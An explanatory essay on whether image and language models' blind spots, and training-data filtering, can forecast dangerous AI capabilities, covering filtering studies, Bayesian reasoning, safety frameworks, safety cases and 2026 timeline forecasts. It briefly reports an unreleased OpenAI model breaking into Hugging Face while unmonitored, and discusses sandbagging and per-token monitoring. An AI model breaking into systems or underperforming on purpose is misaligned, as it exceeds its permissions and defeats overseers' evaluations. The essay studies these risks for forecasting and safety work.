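One safety policy closely resembles a blind spot test. Image generators can produce sexual abuse images of children even when their training data contain none, by combining what they learned from ordinary pictures of children with what they learned from adult sexual content. The child-safety group Thorn and the organisation All Tech Is Human therefore recommend removing images of children from training data that include adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations. The policy assumes that image generators are good at combining things they learned separately, an ability that their failure to draw a full wine glass seemed to show they lacked.

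Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested how well such filtering works. For legal and ethical reasons, they used pictures of a child wearing glasses as a harmless proxy. They trained image generators from scratch on two public collections, of 2.3 million and 34 million pictures, with and without an automatic filter to remove pictures of children. People who did not know the purpose of the study judged whether the generated pictures showed a child with glasses.

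Filtering reduced the success rate, but the filtered generators could still produce the proxy after a few more attempts. The children in their pictures looked at least six years older on average. The filtered models therefore seem to have relied on the most similar people left in the data, much as a generator produces a half-full wine glass when the prompt asks for a full one.

The result is not clean evidence of composition, because the filter missed some children. The best of more than 20 detection methods found 94 percent of the pictures of children. The researchers estimate that about 10,000 such pictures remained in the smaller collection and more than 500,000 in the larger one. Some of those children may have been wearing glasses, so the requested combination may have been rare in the training data rather than absent.

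In a separate test, the researchers asked an existing generator for a Pokémon character that was absent from its training data because it first appeared after the training. They could not get a single picture of it. They also describe an earlier generator whose developers had removed all pictures of people and then could not get it to draw any. Together with the main result, this suggests that it matters a great deal whether a filter removes everything or only nearly everything.

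Filtering also affected things that nobody wanted to remove. Generators trained on the larger collection had more trouble drawing playgrounds, probably because most of its playground pictures included children. Filtered models also drew mothers as older. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that their proxy is simpler than the images the policy aims to prevent, so the real combination could be harder or easier to generate.

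### Does filtering matter if a model can search the web?

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use hazardous information when a prompt supplied it, and many current models can search for information themselves. Critics conclude that even a perfect filter would achieve little, because a model with search can look up any dangerous fact that is online. They argue that developers can prevent this only by training the model to refuse or by monitoring what it does, and that filtering is unnecessary if those measures work well enough.

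An Anthropic employee who works on preventing misuse gave a similar explanation for why the company decided filtering was unsuitable for chemical and biological weapons. Removing only closely related material had little effect. Removing enough to make a difference would probably have meant deleting a lot of ordinary biology and chemistry, which would have made the models much less useful to scientists. The employee expected filtering to become even less effective as models do more of their own research. Anthropic has not published the experiments behind this account, so outsiders can't tell how good the filters were or what the tests measured.

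Supporters of filtering have several replies:

- **Open-weight models.** Anyone can download and change these models, so a developer can't rely on refusals or monitoring. A filter at least ensures that the model doesn't already contain the information.
- **Searching without a model.** O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who have a search tool can also use it themselves. A model that only retrieves a page adds little to what they could already do.
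- **Easier monitoring.** Rathi and Radford argue that a model without the knowledge would have to reason at length about the topic, which would give a monitoring system more to detect.
- **Separate versions.** A company could offer a filtered model to the public and a complete one to registered scientists.

The disagreement depends partly on the kind of help a person needs. If they need a published fact, search can supply it, and filtering offers little protection. Filtering is more useful if the relevant material isn't online, or if using it requires practice that a few web pages can't provide. A model can also read and connect many more pages than a person can, which weakens the point about people searching for themselves. None of the experiments gave a filtered model a search engine and a difficult task, so they don't settle this.

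### Facts, skills and combinations

The results vary a great deal with what the researchers removed:

| What the filter removed | What the model could still do | What brought more of it back |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about biological threats | About as well as guessing on the harder questions | A passage containing the answer |
| Medicine, including facts and their use | Close to guessing on exams, with slow progress as models grew | More later training than after other safeguards |
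| The skill of predicting viral mutations | About a third of the normal gain from scale | Training on other proteins restored part of it, and training on viral proteins nearly all |
| Most pictures of children | Draw children with glasses, though less often and looking older | A few more attempts |
| A single character, completely | Nothing | Later training |

Arbitrary facts seem hardest for a model to recover without outside help. General biology doesn't determine which mutations appeared in a particular experiment, so a model that never trained on the result can only guess. But a model can infer some facts from others, as the experiments on scattered hints showed, and a filter that looks for hazardous documents may leave such hints in place.

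Skills are easier to recover in part because they overlap with permitted skills. A filter can remove every viral protein, but not the chemistry that viruses share with other living things. The same probably applies to the planning, programming and laboratory knowledge needed for a dangerous project, although nobody has tested this at scale. General tendencies overlap even more. O'Brien and colleagues note that removing toxic text has not reliably made models safer. They suspect this is because being toxic doesn't require precise knowledge, whereas answering a virology question does.

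Missing combinations appear easiest for models to recover, but the evidence for this is the weakest. In the child-image study, the model had examples of both parts, and perhaps of the combination itself. The experiments with simple shapes tested combinations that were absent from the training data, and success depended on how many of the other combinations the data covered. None of the language model experiments here removed a hazardous combination while leaving both of its parts in the data. Such an experiment would be the closest equivalent of the full wine glass, and would test the kind of gap that a filter is most likely to leave.

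### The distance to frontier models

All of these models are far smaller than the ones that worry forecasters. The largest has 6.9 billion weights, and its developers neither tried to match the performance of other models that size nor trained it to hold a conversation. It could not reason at length, run experiments on a computer or test thousands of attempts against an automatic check, the methods current models have used to go beyond their training data in mathematics and cybersecurity. The experiments therefore mostly measure what a model absorbs during training rather than what a capable model could work out afterwards.

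*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists two questions that these experiments leave open. One is whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering. The other is whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from data that a filter has classified as harmless. Answering them requires training large models repeatedly on different data, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes such experiments as expensive, error-prone and slow.

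The companies that could afford to train such models publish little about them. OpenAI has stated that it filtered hazardous biological knowledge from the training data of the open-weight model it released in August 2025. But in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, said that the leading companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. Not every developer filters for specific dangers yet. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data, and leaves filters for individual harms to future training.

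## Using a blind spot as evidence in a forecast

Suppose a model fails to draw a full wine glass, and a forecaster wants to know whether this makes a dangerous capability less likely. The answer depends on how often models that have the capability fail at this drawing, compared with models that lack the capability. If both kinds of model fail equally often, the failure should not change the forecast.

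### From a failure to a probability

The figures in this example are invented. Before the test, the forecaster thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the model has a capability nobody has seen it use. Of the models that have the capability, 60 percent fail the blind spot test. Of the models that lack it, 90 percent fail.

Among 1,000 such models, 200 have the capability and 120 of those fail. The other 800 lack it, and 720 of those fail. Of the 840 models that fail, 120 have the capability, so a failure lowers the probability that a model has it from 20 to about 14 percent. Of the 160 that pass, 80 have the capability, so a pass raises the probability to 50 percent.

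The likelihood ratio gives the same answer more quickly. It is the failure rate of models with the capability divided by the failure rate of models without it, and it multiplies the odds:

odds after a failure = odds before × (0.6 / 0.9).

A probability of 20 percent means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying those odds by two-thirds gives 0.167, or a probability of 14 percent. For a pass, the ratio is 0.4 / 0.1, or 4, which makes the odds even, or a probability of 50 percent.

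The failure changes the forecast less than a pass would because most models were going to fail anyway. The next table keeps the starting probability at 20 percent and varies the two rates, which are also invented.

| Failure rate with the capability | Failure rate without it | Probability after a failure | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 14% | 50% |
| 10% | 90% | 3% | 69% |
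| 60% | 99% | 13% | 91% |
| 85% | 90% | 19% | 27% |
| 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| 95% | 90% | 21% | 11% |

A failure is reassuring only if models with the capability rarely fail. If 60 percent of them fail, the probability that a model has the capability can't drop below 13 percent, even if every model without it fails. In the last row, a failure makes the capability slightly more likely. That could happen if a company trained a model mainly on code, which might make it better at breaking into computers and worse at pictures.

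Nobody has measured these two rates for any dangerous capability. Researchers usually know only the overall failure rate, which is not enough to work them out. In the clock test, 17 of the 20 current models, or 85 percent, got at least one picture wrong when the prompt gave the times in digits. The first row of the table implies an overall rate of 84 percent, which fits that result well. But a rate of 85 percent for both kinds of model would also fit, and would make the test useless. GPT-6 Astra is known to have a dangerous capability, in cybersecurity, and still gets easy questions wrong, but one model can't establish a rate.

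A long list of failures may not help much either. Ten clocks set to different times are not independent tests, because a model that can't turn a written time into hand positions will probably fail most of them. The ten failures may therefore be little more evidence than one. If the tests were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of two-thirds, failing all ten would lower the probability from 20 to about 0.4 percent.

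A forecast for a particular date must also include the chance that a model without the capability will gain it by then. Suppose that if the current model lacks the capability, the developer's next model, due in a year, would have a 30 percent chance of gaining it, whatever the current model's test result. The forecaster would then put the probability for next year at 44 percent without the test and 40 percent after a failure. The failure lowers the estimate by four points, compared with six for today's model, and the difference would keep shrinking with each new generation.

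### The best model sets the date

Someone who wants to misuse AI needs only one model that can help, so the average model's failures are a poor guide to when a risk begins. In the clock test, the models got 34 percent of pictures fully right on average with digits, but three of them got every picture right. If drawing unusual clock times were dangerous, the danger would have started with the first of those three, even though eleven other models got nothing right.

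The number of models matters too. If each of 20 models independently had a 14 percent chance of having a capability, the chance that at least one had it would be 95 percent. Companies use similar data and methods, so real models are not independent and the true figure would be lower. It would still be higher than 14 percent unless the models always gained the capability together.

Which models matter to the forecast depends on the risk. For misuse, the date depends on the best model that a malicious person can access. For an accident inside a company, it depends on the best model that exists, including unreleased ones. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the OpenAI model that broke into the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face had not been released. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist,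 Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A forecaster who tested only released models would have dated the risk of such an accident too late.

It makes more sense to test the models that do best on tasks related to the dangerous capability, because the model that draws clocks best may not be the closest to having it. The test should then give those models the strongest tools and the most attempts that a real attacker could have.

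### Less warning for tasks with many parts

Occasional successes may warn a forecaster of a dangerous capability before it becomes reliable, but the warning comes less far ahead for tasks with many parts. This is because the chance of completing a task is the product of the chances of completing its parts (the multiplicative rule).

Suppose a model's success rate at a single skill rises by five percentage points every three months. Going from 10 to 50 percent takes two years. Now suppose a task needs ten such skills, all independent and equally well developed. The success rate for the whole task reaches 10 percent when each skill is at 79 percent, and 50 percent when each is at 93 percent. Each skill takes about eight months to go from 79 to 93 percent, so the warning time is two-thirds shorter even though the skills improve no faster.

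In practice there may be even less warning. A tester who makes ten attempts at a task with a 1 percent success rate will usually see ten failures. If a computer can easily check each attempt, an attacker can keep trying until one works, so the model may already be dangerous by the time a tester sees the first success.

Testing the parts of a task separately gives earlier warning, as long as the testers know what the parts are. They also have to test the whole task, because combining the parts may be a separate skill.

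Developers have tried to allow for rapid improvement between tests. An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer". In October 2024, the company acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that margin and could not confidently predict the margin with its methods, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) notes, as a limitation of its assessment of misaligned models, that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

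### Known threats and new ones in safety frameworks

AI developers publish safety frameworks that name the capabilities they consider dangerous and the precautions each one requires. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks both distinguish between helping people with existing threats and creating new ones.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) summarises High as a capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as one that could open unprecedented new routes. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, has separate thresholds for "non-novel" and "novel" chemical and biological weapons. The table gives both companies' biological and chemical thresholds.

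| Developer | Known threats | New threats |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: the model gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Critical: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat |
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | The model can replace scarce experts, so that a well-funded team could design and use a new weapon with effects comparable to or worse than COVID-19 |

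The division is not exact, because a model also reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can make even a known biological threat from start to finish without human help when connected to laboratory equipment.

A blind spot is more relevant to new threats than to known ones. A model can help with a known weapon without going beyond its training data if the data describe how to make it. A failure to draw a full wine glass would then be irrelevant, unless the developer had filtered those descriptions out. A new weapon would require something that no document contains. Even then, a model might reach Anthropic's threshold by applying published methods as well as a leading specialist would, without inventing new ones.

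OpenAI's tests are much closer to the feared task than the wine glass test is. The company first runs automated tests of related tasks, after setting the score that would cause concern. If the results warrant it, the company then does "deep dives", which can include expert testing and laboratory studies. For biological weapons, the tests cover five stages, from the initial idea to release, and include questions about fixing problems in the laboratory. OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, using its most capable settings and the best available supporting software. It still regards the result of any one round as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because people may later find better ways to use the model.

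This attitude to failure differs from that of a forecaster who treats a blind spot as a limit. A model's success at a task proves that it can do it, but a failure proves only that it didn't do it under those conditions.

Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of its policy as current on December 2. Most of OpenAI's framework dates from 2023, according to Constantin. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, but it does not appear to have published the new version yet.

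### What an inability argument requires

A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four kinds of argument that it can use:

- **Inability.** The system is not capable of causing a catastrophe.
- **Control.** Safeguards would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness.** It could cause a catastrophe but won't.
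- **Deference.** Credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

Forecasting from a model's blind spots is a loose kind of inability argument. Clymer and colleagues define inability as "total", but a list of failures shows only that a model failed at the tasks on the list.

To infer total inability from those failures, a developer would have to work out how the system could cause a catastrophe and which abilities it would need in each case. The developer would then need tests that a capable model would almost certainly pass. In the invented example, a single test could lower the probability from 20 to 1 percent only if fewer than 4 percent of capable models failed it, instead of 60 percent.

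The tests would also have to reflect how people will use the model. A failure in a plain conversation shows little about what the model could do if someone fine-tuned it, connected it to laboratory software or ran it thousands of times. If the model has an incentive to do badly, its failures are even weaker evidence. OpenAI's framework lists this problem, called sandbagging, as a research area, and suggests either working around it or using a cautiously high estimate of what the model can do.

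Developers have so far argued that their models are safe because they are unable to do serious harm, but that argument is getting harder to make. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would probably rest on inability and that later ones could not, because models would eventually cross the capability thresholds. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to release in the areas it tracked. Less than 17 months later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

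Developers then have to rely more on control. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system samples the model's internal activity at every token and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. It increases the computing needed by about 20 percent, and OpenAI now requires it for reinforcement learning on all its most capable models.

Anthropic has moved in the same direction. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Its current policy allows a safety case about sabotage by AI systems to "rely heavily on capability limitations" while the risk is merely plausible. Later cases should also draw on restrictions, monitoring and evidence about the models' tendencies. Anthropic's August risk report already combines these kinds of evidence. The first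 of its eight claims about misaligned models is that they are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and most of the others concern the models' tendencies and the safeguards around them.

### What forecasters relied on in late 2026

Several forecasters shortened their timelines in November 2026, based mainly on how quickly AI was advancing in research and mathematics rather than on what it failed to draw.

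The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, relied most on a report by METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, but would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7.

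Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 percent. They then kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In those, the median date for an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the date moved later. Simpler trend lines gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

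All the authors now expect such an AI in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The author who expected it soonest had previously given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

Keeping only the simulations that match a measurement uses the same reasoning as the wine glass example, because both favour the possibilities that made the evidence likely. But the evidence here is much closer to the event being forecast than a full wine glass is to a weapon, since a measured speed-up in AI research is already a partial form of automated AI research. Still, the forecast relies heavily on a single estimate with a wide range, and it uses a model that had just been badly wrong about the quantity being estimated.

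The group had trouble choosing a proxy before. Its original model used METR's time horizons, which measure how long a coding task AI can complete. But nobody knew what time horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The group came to prefer estimates of how much AI speeds up software engineers. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5, and the forecasters estimate how long that gain takes to double. A forecaster who used blind spots would have a harder version of the same problem, since nobody knows what score on clocks would correspond to a dangerous capability.

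The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes a similar change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Mathematics was an important reason. Patel grants the philosopher Toby Ord's point that AI has shown very little ability to ask powerful questions or open up new fields, and has mostly solved problems that people had already defined. But he argues that this ability matters more in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand, so they often value a proof for the ideas behind it. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new training method works, and they can find out by trying it.

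This argument also assumes a transfer, from success in mathematics to success in AI research. That is more plausible than the transfer from wine glasses to weapons because researchers can check results in both fields. But testing a new way to train a large model may take far more computing and time than checking a proof with a program like Lean.

In a debate published as Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

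Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about how much AI can speed up its own development. Kokotajlo thinks that once AI automates AI research, progress will probably accelerate a lot. Erdil doubts that better AI could keep finding much more efficient ways to use a fixed supply of computing power and a roughly fixed supply of real data. Erdil's case for a longer timeline therefore doesn't depend on current models being weak, so a new wine glass or clock result would do little to settle the dispute.

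### Designing a better test

A blind spot test would be more useful to forecasters if researchers designed it to measure the two failure rates. They would need models whose training data they know. For example, they could train several models on open data, removing chosen combinations from the data for some of them, and record how far each request is from the nearest remaining examples.

A program could choose the requests at random from a list of rare configurations. With 400 requests, a measured failure rate of 50 percent would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. To keep the requests out of training data, researchers should leave them unpublished and draw a new sample for each round of tests. They should run each round on both old and new models.

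Researchers should make each request in several forms, such as digits, a description in words and a reference picture. They should report the results for each form separately, since some forms, such as a reference picture of a dial, reveal part of the answer. They could also strengthen the model's internal signal for the missing attribute, or fine-tune the model on related examples.

Several answers to the same request show how reliable a model is, while several training runs show whether a failure comes from the data and design or from chance. Chance made a large difference in the small models that drew arrows.

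The test also needs a harmless proxy for the dangerous capability, and a picture of a glass is a poor one. A better proxy would match the feared task in at least four ways:

1. **The kind of gap.** The training data should lack the same sort of thing, whether that is a fact, a skill or a combination, since filtering affects each differently.
2. **The number of steps.** A task with ten steps can fail in ways that a single picture can't.
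3. **The cost of checking.** The model should be able to find out whether an attempt worked about as quickly as it could in the real task.
4. **The tools.** The model should have the same kind of access to search, software or equipment as a real user.

For cybersecurity, the proxy could be finding flaws in programs written in an invented language, with a computer checking each attempt. For biology, researchers could remove a crucial step from a long but harmless laboratory procedure and ask the model to fill it in. People would then have to carry out the model's version to see whether it worked. That would be slow and expensive, but the slowness is what makes the real task hard, and a quicker proxy would leave it out.

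Researchers could then sort the models by whether they can do the proxy task and compare how often each group fails the blind spot test. They would need many models to estimate these rates precisely. If 12 out of 20 capable models failed, the estimated rate would be 60 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval would run from 36 to 81 percent. Even if the rate for the other models were known to be 90 percent, a failure could lower the original 20 percent to anything from 9 to 18 percent. There are far fewer than 20 leading models with any particular dangerous capability, so most of the data would have to come from smaller models. Researchers would then have to assume that the result holds for larger models and for the dangerous capability itself.

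Forecasters can test part of that assumption by recording predictions in advance and scoring them, as the AI Futures Project did with its *AI 2027* scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75 percent. By November, the group estimated that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Without specific predictions to grade, it would have been easy to miss that the scenario was too fast by one measure and too slow by another.

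Each forecaster could record two probabilities that a model will succeed at the proxy task, one before seeing the blind spot results and one after. A common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. With the invented rates of 60 and 90 percent, a well-calibrated forecaster's average score would improve from 0.160 to 0.143. It would take many forecasts to distinguish such a small gain from luck.
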